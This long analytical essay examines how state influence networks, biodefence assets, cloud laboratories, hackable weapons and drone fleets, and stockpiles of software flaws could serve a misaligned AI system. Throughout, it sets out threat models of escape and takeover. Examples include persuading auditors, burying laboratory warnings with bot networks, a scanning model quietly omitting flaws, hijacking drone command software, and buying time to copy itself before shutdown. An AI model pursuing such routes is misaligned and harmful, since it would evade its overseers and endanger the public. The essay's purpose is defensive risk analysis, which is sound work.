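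A misaligned AI system seeking access or allies would need to persuade only a few people. To get a password from one administrator, it could use an ordinary email account or its own chat window, and would not need a thousand personas. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a misaligned model inside a popular chatbot would have the willing listeners and long conversations that GoLaxy has to work to get. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that such a system could persuade the people who audit it. Their experiments do not show how well that would work, because an auditor has a duty to be suspicious and has more at stake than the participants' £1.

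State-run accounts would be more useful for causing delay. If a laboratory published a warning about a model, a network of established accounts could bury it under other posts or report it to the platform as abuse. Ohlberg notes that even simple bot networks can censor in this way at sensitive moments. This kind of censorship does not require convincing anyone, so the weak evidence that persuasion works is less reassuring here.

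The same accounts could amplify a dispute over whether to shut the system down, though people would probably do much of the arguing without them. Using state channels would be risky because intelligence agencies watch them, and an argument for keeping an AI system running would attract suspicion if it first appeared on a pro-Kremlin website.

### Detection and removal

State campaigns have prompted much of the defensive work. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes a series of reports and takedowns involving OpenAI, Meta and the research company Graphika in one summer. GoLaxy has already abandoned mass automation for slower methods because of platforms' detection. Platforms look for coordination between accounts, so they could also catch a misaligned system that ran many of them, but they would not detect a single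 persuasive conversation in private.

Some AI developers now protect their models from propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed the Pravda network's sites from its training data. However, a list of banned sites is a weak filter for search results. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) labelled 2,183 results in nine languages and found that such a list missed most pages supporting Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried it too. The best language model tested scored 0.73 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed pages with false alarms.

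Other defences have weakened. The Trump administration dismantled teams at the State Department, the FBI and CISA that used to warn the public about foreign influence campaigns. Studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

### The four questions for an influence system

Unlike an exploit, a fake account can become more valuable with age, until the platform removes it. Profiles of people go out of date as they change jobs and opinions. Data on which messages persuade people should stay useful for longer, though arguments about one issue may not carry over to the next. The Pravda network's articles can remain in AI training data after its websites go offline.

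An AI system that broke into GoLaxy's dashboard could control hundreds of accounts at once, but only while the company's devices and internet connections kept working. GoLaxy also uses models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and if one of them were misaligned, it could covertly draft posts that served its own aims, though human operators might notice. Any system able to publish web pages could copy the Pravda network's method without breaking into the network.

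AI models can clearly persuade people, because they have outperformed the best human persuaders researchers could recruit. But in every experiment, researchers told the model what to argue and found it an audience. The agents at OpenAI, which chose their own methods, rarely reasoned about deceiving people.

With a state's influence system, a misaligned AI would not have to spend months building up accounts or find people to supply phones and payments. The influence system would add little to the AI's ability to persuade someone who is already talking to it. The advantage would matter most if the AI had only days to make it look as if many independent people were speaking at once.

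## The anthrax letters, automated laboratories and the misuse of biodefence assets

States keep dangerous microbes to develop vaccines, treatments and tests against them. This work, called biodefence, requires laboratories to hold organisms that an attacker would want. The 2001 anthrax letters are the best-known case in which a defensive programme was apparently the source of an attack.

### The letters of 2001

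In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes containing anthrax bacteria to two US senators and to media organisations in New York and Florida. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. They also contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and two large sorting centres stayed shut for more than two years.

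The five people who died were all infected with the same anthrax strain, Ames. Scientists had isolated it in Texas in 1981 and sent it to the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, a biodefence laboratory, which had kept it since. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of the strain.

The FBI took years to settle on a suspect. In 2002 the public learned that investigators were interested in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the institute in the late 1990s. They later cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the relevant batch. In 2007, genetic tests led them to a single flask, which an Army scientist, Bruce Ivins, had created and maintained. Investigators then used alibis, laboratory records and emails to rule out the other people with access. Prosecutors were preparing charges when Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, so no court tested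 the evidence. The government closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had "acted alone", according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*.

The scientific part of that evidence is weaker than the FBI's conclusion suggests. The FBI requested an independent study, the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the reviewers agreed that the strain was Ames and that its genetic features were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask. But they found that the FBI had not fully explored other explanations for the similarities and that its data did not rule out other sources. The reviewers took no position on anyone's guilt and saw no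 classified material. The Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* says the government's case had always rested on the whole investigation, not on the science alone.

If the FBI was right, a trusted scientist attacked the public with material from his own defensive programme, an insider's crime like Peter Williams's sale of exploits. Even if the FBI had the wrong man, the bacteria probably came from a laboratory, because the Ames strain is so rare in nature. It might have been a different laboratory, since others around the world also held the strain. Either way, a person had to handle the material, which an AI system without a body could not have done.

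### Four kinds of biodefence asset

Biodefence also produces information and equipment, and an AI system could reach some of these more easily than a flask.

| Asset | Who guards it | Can software alone reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen collections | The laboratory, under government rules | No, a person has to remove the material |
| Threat-assessment data | Government agencies and their contractors | Yes, by breaking into the right network |
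| Specialised AI models | The developer, unless anyone can download the model | Yes |
| Laboratory capacity | The company or institute that runs it | Partly: orders arrive by software, but people supply the materials |

American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and their staff must pass background checks. Software could break into a laboratory's inventory records and learn what its freezers contain, but it would have to deceive or pay someone with access to get the pathogens.

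Threat-assessment data consists of studies of how an attack might happen and where the defences would fail. The Department of Justice gives an example in its account of Hatfill, who seemed to know how someone might carry out an anthrax attack by post. This looked suspicious, but people in biodefence often wrote such scenarios for training. Such a file is as easy to copy as a password, but discovering the theft does not make it useless, because repairing a weakness in a country's public health system may take years, rather than the minutes it takes to change a password.

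Companies build biological AI models mainly for medicine and research, and less for conflict. Access to the strongest ones depends partly on who the user is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, blocks risky biological work, while Mythos lets vetted life scientists do more of it. A thief who copied the model file would get the abilities of both versions without the classifiers that run alongside the model.

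### How an automated laboratory carries out an order

A cloud laboratory is a set of robots that customers control over the internet. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, runs one in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues' *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to this laboratory and gave the model the goal of making a protein more cheaply. The protein was harmless and glowed green, so the instruments could measure how much each mixture had produced.

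GPT-5 specified what should go into each of the 384 small wells on a plastic plate. A program checked that the laboratory stocked the ingredients and that the robots could dispense the amounts. Other software turned each design that passed into instructions for the machines. Robotic arms and a track then moved the plate between instruments that added liquids, kept the plate warm and measured the glow. The laboratory sent the results to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next batch.

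The laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates in six rounds. The whole project covered about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates in six months, or roughly 200 mixtures a day, though OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives these totals for the six rounds alone. The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe.

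GPT-5 was responsible for only part of that saving. Before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff improved two of the most expensive ingredients. The researchers also gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper containing the rival recipe. Results then improved sharply, but the researchers did not separate the effects of these changes. The new recipe also works better for some proteins than for others. When the researchers tried one version on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six.

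People also prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines and wrote all the robots' protocols. GPT-5 only chose mixtures within limits they had set. It often suggested ingredients that the laboratory did not stock, and staff bought those they could find for sale. A misaligned system might get materials in the same way, by making a request that sounds scientifically reasonable. Staff could refuse the request, but only if they understood what the ingredient was for.

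The automatic check looked for experiments that the robots could not perform, not for dangerous ones, and it missed some ordinary mistakes. In one of two badly flawed plates, GPT-5 changed an amount it should have left alone, and the wells received too much liquid. The researchers then added a rule against this. To stop dangerous orders, a laboratory would also need rules against them, written by people who could anticipate such orders.

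### Beginners at the laboratory bench

Robots could matter a great deal for misuse because written instructions are often not enough to make an experiment work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI models help beginners. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, about half of them from biological fields. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

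Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received training in safety and in using AI, but no instructions for the experiments. The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a type of virus not known to cause disease. The main test was whether a participant could complete a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

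Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. In the cell-growing task, however, 68.8% of the AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group had a higher completion rate for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks.

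The result does not rule out a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a slight handicap and a large benefit. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

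Part of the difficulty was tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and practising, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder. Another obstacle was that the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and ingredients, and beginners could not easily spot the errors.

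An automated laboratory could remove the need for manual skill. A robot dispenses a measured drop without years of practice, and an AI model can send it instructions without having to teach a beginner. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for AI combined with tools that automate laboratory work.

The Ginkgo project is only partial evidence that this would happen. Its robots repeated one procedure that experienced staff had designed, and the mixtures contained no living cells. Keeping cells alive for weeks and noticing when something has gone wrong take different skills from running that procedure. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory work still has "practical details that need experienced operators". Without such operators, a customer might have the robots carry out a badly designed experiment exactly as instructed.

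### What developers say about newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Anthropic sorts its newer models by two thresholds. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had placed Claude Opus 5 at the same level in July.

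A CB-1 rating is compatible with the trial's finding that AI made no clear difference to the final result. The trial counted what beginners finished, while the rating is a company's judgement about what more capable models could do for people with some technical background. No research group appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models, so how much they improve results in a real laboratory is unknown.

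Outsiders have also questioned how well the company can measure the higher threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* calls for new CB-2 tests, more tests with human participants, and independent risk assessments. According to the review, Anthropic last introduced an automated CB-2 test in May.

These ratings mainly concern people who misuse a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra refused most prompts designed to trick it into giving dangerous help, including help with biology, even without the public product's extra safeguards. These refusals help protect against malicious customers, but a model pursuing its own goals would not need anyone to prompt it. Anthropic assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment separately, and has raised its rating from very low to low because of incidents in which models overreached in cybersecurity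 tests.

### Screening of customers and DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. The customer sends a genetic sequence as text, and the company ships the DNA. Careful suppliers check who the customer is and whether the order has a legitimate purpose. They also compare the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and a specialist reviews any worrying match before the company decides whether to fill the order.

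This screening is incomplete. Suppliers differ in how thoroughly they screen, so a determined buyer may look for a careless one. Comparing orders with known threats is less reliable when the threat is new, and customer checks can fail when someone misuses a real institution's name. Anthropic has tested whether a model could get past DNA screening. The trial by Hong and colleagues did not test this barrier, because the organisers supplied the DNA.

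A misaligned system outside any laboratory would have trouble passing the customer check because it has no employer or legal identity. It would have to pose as a customer or use a human accomplice. An agent already working for a laboratory would order through an approved account as part of its job. The sequence check would then be the main remaining safeguard, unless the laboratory required a named person to approve each order. This approval would cost little compared with the price of most orders, and it would also catch honest mistakes.

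### What biodefence buys

Biodefence laboratories also helped respond to the anthrax letters. Between October and December 2001, the Laboratory Response Network, a group of American laboratories that prepare for such emergencies, tested more than 120,000 samples. According to the Department of Justice, ten thousand people who might have been exposed took antibiotics. Nobody knows how many people would have fallen ill without these measures. The case also advanced microbial forensics, the use of genetic evidence to trace an outbreak to its source.

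Most of this protection works against any attacker, as hardening computers does, and vaccines also help in natural outbreaks. Disease surveillance can detect an outbreak before anyone knows its cause. Unlike a secret exploit, a stored pathogen also has a direct defensive use, because a laboratory can test vaccines against it. The case that biodefence makes the world safer overall is therefore stronger than the same case for secret exploits.

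The case for keeping biodefence assets is stronger for some than for others. The first laboratory to hold a pathogen may make a vaccine possible, while the tenth may do little more than give more people access to it. A study of a country's weak points protects people only if someone fixes them. Governments could keep most of the benefit with fewer pathogen collections and fewer copies of the most sensitive studies. Restricting access would also make an attack easier to trace. The FBI could clear Hatfill because only some of the institute's rooms held the batch it was looking for.

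### The four questions for a biodefence asset

Pathogen collections last far longer than exploits. The Ames strain had been in storage for about twenty years when someone used it in the letters. Threat assessments stay useful until defences change, and a laboratory keeps working as long as someone maintains and supplies it.

A misaligned AI system that can break into the networks holding the data and the AI models could steal both, but it would need a person's help to obtain pathogens. A cloud laboratory falls between these cases, because the system could send it an order but would have to get past the screening and the staff. This would again be easiest for an insider, in this case the laboratory's own AI agent.

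GPT-5 directed thousands of real experiments at Ginkgo, but people chose the goal, which was harmless, and helped throughout. There is no public evidence that an AI system has made a harmful organism on its own. A system that could do so would also need a reason to release the organism. An epidemic would endanger the system itself for as long as it depended on people to run power stations and data centres, rather than on robots as in *AI 2027*.

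A pathogen sample or a working laboratory could greatly help even a very capable AI system, because intelligence alone does not produce physical material. The laboratory would probably be more useful, but its development depends less on conflict. Companies are automating laboratories to develop drugs and cut costs, and would continue even if every biodefence programme closed. Conflict instead gives rise to collections of dangerous organisms and studies of how an attack might succeed.

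## The GAO weapon tests and whether armed systems could be taken over

Computers already steer and aim many modern weapons, so an AI system that took over those computers would gain physical force without having to build anything. The best public evidence on how hard such a takeover might be comes from *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report examined the results of tests in which Pentagon teams tried to hack into American weapons, most of which were still in development.

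### What the testers managed

Nearly every major weapon programme tested between 2012 and 2017 had flaws serious enough to endanger its mission. In one case, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up online.

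One team took over the operators' terminals, watched what appeared on their screens and could manipulate the system. Another displayed a message telling the operators to insert two quarters to continue.

Operators often did not notice the test teams. One team worked for several weeks without detection, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When a team rebooted one weapon system, the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed anyway. On another weapon, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the staff had stopped paying attention to it. Some programmes had also left known flaws in place, and one had fixed only 1 of the 20 found in an earlier test.

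Officials from some weapon programmes said the tests were unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. The test organisations and the NSA replied that this extra help made up for the far greater time and money that real attackers have. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The Pentagon barred one team from attacking a contractor's network that the weapon used, and another from attacking through classified networks. The testers mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill.

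The reply is convincing for state hackers, who can spend years on a target, but the officials had a point about access. At least one weapon kept out remote attackers but not people who could physically reach it, and GAO does not say where the two-person team started. GAO also names no weapons, and its examples involve screens, data and crashes, with none describing a tester aiming or firing anything. In response to the report, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department was "continuously strengthening" its defences, according to MeriTalk.

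### GAO's later findings

In a follow-up, GAO (2021) found that the Pentagon was doing more cyber tests but had signed some weapon contracts without cybersecurity requirements in them.

Progress has since been uneven. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that fewer major programmes than the year before had completed their cyber assessments by the recommended stage. Only four of 19 programmes on a faster development track had done so or planned to. The programme to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber plans to run two of its main cyber tests after production starts, when flaws are harder to fix.

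Most programmes also had no strategy for "zero trust", an approach that checks every request for access, even one from inside the network. These checks would slow an intruder who had broken into one part of a weapon and wanted to reach the rest. They would also help against a misaligned model that the military itself had installed.

According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff cuts have left the Pentagon's operational test office less able to supervise testing for 173 weapon programmes, and some remaining staff now cover types of weapons they know little about.

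The 2026 findings cover when the Pentagon tests its weapons and who supervises the tests. They don't show how often testers get in, or whether two people would still need only a day to take control of a weapon.

### Cheap drones and the software that directs them

Since 2018, the Pentagon has begun ordering armed machines in much larger numbers. Through one programme, Drone Dominance, it expects to spend $1 billion by 2027 on more than 200,000 small attack drones, or about $5,000 each, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Picks 25 Vendors for Drone Dominance Phase I*.

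Deliveries to the field are still far smaller. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, received more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 unmanned vessels in 2026. A one-way drone destroys itself when it hits its target.

In April 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $75 billion for drones and defences against them. This included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office with a budget of $225.9 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). In October, the Pentagon announced that it was absorbing the group into a new task force. It hopes to have an Autonomous Warfare Command working a year later. UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* notes that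 the command needs approval from Congress, which had not yet passed the budget either.

One person can't steer hundreds of drones, so armies want command software that takes a goal, such as searching an area, and divides the work among the drones. Jules Hurst, a senior Pentagon official, said in April that the autonomous warfare group was testing such software with companies. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that in earlier exercises the software often failed to identify targets or coordinate a fleet.

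If the command software does come to work well, it will be a much more valuable target than any single drone, because someone who controls it can send orders to the whole fleet. The orders will have the correct codes, so the drones will follow them, and the attacker won't have to break the encryption on any radio link.

Buying drones from several makers reduces the danger of losing a whole fleet at once. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of breaking any one maker's software. If a single maker supplies every drone, the chance of losing them all is 20%. If ten makers each supply a tenth, and each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of losing half or more is about 3%. The average loss is a fifth of the fleet either way, but very large losses are much less likely with ten makers.

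A single command program for all ten makers' drones would bring the danger back. The Pentagon has good reason to want one because it has struggled to use drones from different companies together.

### Seizing power with part of an army

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that controlling part of an armed force may be enough to seize power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because they could prevent the rest of the army from intervening.

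Coup plotters today have to persuade soldiers to join them. If autonomous machines replaced many of those soldiers, someone could instead take over the machines, disabling some and using the others. They might need to exploit only a few flaws if one developer's AI had designed most of the machines in a hurry and reused the same software. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say that current military systems are not autonomous or widespread enough for such a coup.

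They worry mainly about human plotters, such as heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies. They treat a misaligned system as a complication, because people might seize power with AI they wrongly trust and then lose that power to it.

The history of coups is weaker evidence about an AI system acting for itself. A coup often succeeds because other soldiers expect it to and stand aside. Soldiers who would accept a general as their new ruler might well fight a machine. The system could avoid this by giving orders in an officer's name or by helping a human leader who depended on it, but then it would have to keep up the deception. It would also need fewer accomplices than a human plotter, so fewer people could betray it.

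Seizing power also matters because the drones alone might not do enough damage to count as a catastrophe. If each of the 200,000 drones in the Drone Dominance order killed one person, the total would be well below the several million deaths in Chin's definition. A much larger disaster would have to come from what followed, such as a lasting dictatorship or a war between nuclear powers.

### Fuel, ammunition and repair

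Dubber and Lazar point out that a rogue robot soon needs fuel, ammunition and repairs. Hijacked weapons need them too. The owners' crews usually provide them, and would stop once they realised they had lost control of the weapons.

The Pentagon's spending plans support this objection. The drone request covers maintenance and training as well as purchases, according to Task & Purpose. *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* reports that it would also pay for a logistics network to keep the drones working. In October 2025, most American-made drones also relied on Chinese components, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon's DOGE Unit to Revamp Military Drone Program* (2025).

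The number of working machines in a hijacked fleet could depend heavily on how long it goes without supplies. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 gets no supplies and loses a fifth of its working machines each day, a rate invented for illustration. It would have 640 left after two days, 107 after ten, and one after thirty.

A seizure of power might take only two days, so the objection is weak against a short, decisive attack. It is especially weak for one-way drones, which fly once and never need repair. But someone still has to charge each drone, arm it and put it on a launcher, so the danger is greatest in a war or crisis, when crews have already prepared many drones.

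The objection also fails if supply is automatic. If robots add r machines to the fleet each day and a fraction a of the fleet breaks down, its size settles at

N = r / a.

If the fleet loses a fifth of its machines each day and receives 50 new or repaired ones, it stays at 250 for as long as deliveries continue. The robots making those deliveries would also need electricity and spare parts, so the whole supply chain would have to run without people or have large stocks. *AI 2027* describes a future robot economy of this kind, but no country has one now.

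Supply crews might also keep working because they do not know about the hijacking. GAO's testers sometimes spent weeks inside a weapon system unnoticed. An AI system that controlled the command software could send routine requests for fuel and ammunition, and the crews would fill them. The crews would stop soon after the machines did something their owners plainly had not ordered.

After that, the objection is strong. To hold a country for months, the system would need many people to keep working, and the machines guarding them would need supplies too. A short attack would help the system most if it brought a lasting gain, such as time for the system to copy itself to other data centres before anyone could switch it off.

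### Drones that resist jamming

War has also led armies to protect their drones from interference. In Ukraine, both sides use jammers, which drown out the radio signal between a pilot and a drone. Engineers have responded with radios that hop between frequencies and drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. Some drones also carry software that steers them through the last part of the flight if the signal fails.

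A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the United States needed to learn from the large-scale, low-cost drone warfare in Ukraine. The Switchblade 600, an American attack drone that costs about $100,000, struggled against electronic interference, according to Newsmax. A Pentagon analysis found that many other systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed GPS and communications.

These measures would make it harder for a misaligned system to interfere with a drone from outside. A cable, for instance, prevents anyone from sending the drone false orders by radio. But it doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over the pilot's computer, and encrypted radio links don't help if the command software is misaligned.

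As with ECHOTRIBBLE, resistance to outside control can also make a machine harder for its owners to stop. If a drone lands when it loses its signal, jamming is an easy way to stop it, whoever is controlling it. Building the drone to fly on to its target without a signal makes it useful in battle, but then its owners can't call it back.

Forethought recommends a human-controlled remote off-switch that works whether or not the drone's AI obeys commands. An army might resist the idea because an enemy who learned the code could ground the army's whole fleet. A separate receiver with its own codes would make this less likely, but the signal would still have to get through any jamming.

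Armies could also shoot down or jam hijacked drones. ExecutiveGov reports that Central Command received more than 24,000 counter-drone systems in 2026, about 18 for every attack drone. Crews could use these systems against a hijacked American drone if they realised in time that it was hostile. Jammers would be less useful against drones built to resist jamming, and no counter-drone system would help if the hijacker controlled it too.

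### The four questions for an armed system

Software flaws can persist for years in stored weapons. In 2018, officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days but that testing a patch could take months. Some weapons can receive updates only when they return to certain places. An intruder may therefore keep access to a weapon for longer than to an office computer.

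For a misaligned AI system outside the military, weapons would be harder to reach than most companies' networks, because most weapons have no direct internet connection. An attacker might still get in through a removable drive, a radio receiver or another system on the same network. A model that the military had put in its command software would already be on a military network.

How well a misaligned AI could use a hijacked fleet would depend on the quality of the machines. A capable AI might coordinate drones better than the Pentagon's software did in 2025, but it could not have fixed the rudder failure that sent an unmanned boat out of control in one exercise. It would also need people to load and launch most weapons.

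Hijacking weapons would save a misaligned system much of the work of building them, because even a very capable system can't make explosives and engines with intelligence alone. It would have less need to hijack weapons if it already controlled automated factories. It might also avoid force while persuasion or hacking could get it what it wanted, since an attack by armed machines would give people an obvious reason to unite against it.

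## Project Glasswing and whether conflict makes software harder to exploit

Many of the break-ins described so far relied on fixable mistakes, such as the default passwords that GAO's testers looked up online. If conflict leads people to fix enough of them, a misaligned system will find fewer ways in, whatever tools it has stolen. Project Glasswing is a large recent attempt to fix such mistakes. Anthropic gives companies access to Claude Mythos, which the NSA reportedly uses for attack, so that they can find and fix flaws in their own software.

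### Who received Mythos, and what they found

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026, expecting other developers to build equally capable models before long. It later described the first group as roughly 50 organisations. Its launch page names the main partners and then mentions "over 40 additional organizations". According to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), the main partners were 12 companies, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft. News reports often give a figure of about 40 organisations, which covers only part of the group.

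On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations were joining the project, for a total of about 200. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so fewer than 200 may have been using the model at first.

By late May, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser. But Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total.

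### Found, fixed and installed

Anthropic has published more detail on a separate effort, in which it uses its models to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this software. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows the status of the findings as of 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws identified by the models | 37,966 |
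| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Patches installed by users | No count |

Not every report went through every stage, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. In May the share was 6% (97 of 1,596), according to dashboard figures in a mailing-list message on Openwall (2026).

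Fixing software flaws is slow mainly because it takes people's time. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that scan their own code can move faster. In three weeks, they used another Anthropic product to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

The number of confirmed flaws also needs to be interpreted carefully because it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer does not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

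Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had examined 34 and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were real but minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The article also reports Garrity's finding that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, about a third of the number on the dashboard. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells information about flaws, but Garrity used data that Anthropic had published and others can check.

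Anthropic does not count how many users have installed the patches. The volume of patches makes installing them harder. Microsoft released nearly 1,100 in November 2026, compared with about 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Many owners were already slow to install patches, and attackers still exploit the delay. Hackaday also reports that in November someone tampered with scripts on the websites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN, to send visitors with older iPhones to the Coruna kit.

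### The four questions for a list of unrepaired flaws

Searching for software flaws in order to fix them also produces a list of unfixed flaws, a stockpile that could be used for attacks whatever its owner intends. Each flaw remains exploitable until a patch exists and users have installed it, which for some equipment means indefinitely.

Anthropic, six security firms and hundreds of software projects hold parts of the list, so a misaligned system could look for it in many places. The system might also be one of the models doing the scanning, in which case it could report most of what it found and leave out a few useful flaws. Reviewers check the findings they receive, and they would notice an omission only if someone else found the same flaw.

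A system would have to write an exploit to use an entry on the list. As with Coruna, the list would be less useful to a system that can find flaws by itself than to a weaker one, which would learn from it where to look.

### A pool of 1,000 flaws

Whether this searching makes software safer depends on who else is searching. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that in many kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. The search for software flaws is one of their examples.

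A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a program has N flaws, that the attacker and the defender each find a share p of them independently, and that the defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed:

A = N × p × (1 − p).

Suppose the program has 1,000 flaws. If each side finds 5%, the attacker finds 50, but the defender has repaired 2.5 of those on average, which leaves 47.5. If each finds 50%, the attacker is left with 250. If each finds 95%, the attacker finds 950, but the defender has repaired 902.5 of those on average, which again leaves 47.5. Better tools on both sides therefore make the program easier to attack until each side finds half the flaws, and harder to attack after that.

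The calculation assumes that every repair reaches every machine at once. Suppose instead that a share u of machines lack any given patch. An average machine then also has some flaws that both sides know about:

A = N × p × (1 − p) + u × N × p².

| Share each side finds | All patches installed | 10% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.8 | 48.8 |
| 50% | 250 | 275 | 375 |
| 95% | 47.5 | 137.8 | 498.8 |

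Slow patch installation hardly matters when both sides find few flaws, but it matters a great deal when both find 95% of them. At that rate, if a tenth of patches are missing, the attacker has almost three times as many usable flaws as with prompt installation. If half are missing, the improvement disappears, and the attacker gains from every advance in search tools.

Glasswing tries to avoid the dangerous middle of the table by giving defenders the better tool first. If the defender finds 95% of the 1,000 flaws and the attacker finds 5%, the attacker is left with 2.5 flaws that the defender missed. If the shares are reversed, the attacker is left with 902.5. The head start may be short, since Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

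The two sides' searches are probably not independent either. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, say they have seen several cases of a different researcher finding a flaw that AI tools had already identified. If attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, the defender's repairs remove more of the attacker's stock of flaws than the formula predicts. The overlap also makes delays in patching more dangerous, because an attacker is more likely to find a flaw before it is fixed.

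Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, or where it now falls in the table. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model, which suggests that earlier searches had missed most of them. Programmers also keep adding new flaws. An attacker may need only one, so a fall from 250 flaws to 47.5 might not make a break-in much less likely.

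### Flaws that governments keep

An intelligence agency that finds a software flaw may prefer to exploit it, so defenders can't be assumed to repair every flaw they find. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials from several agencies weigh the flaw's value for spying against the danger to the software's users, then either tell the maker or keep the flaw secret. The government published the rules in 2017, a few months after the WannaCry attack.

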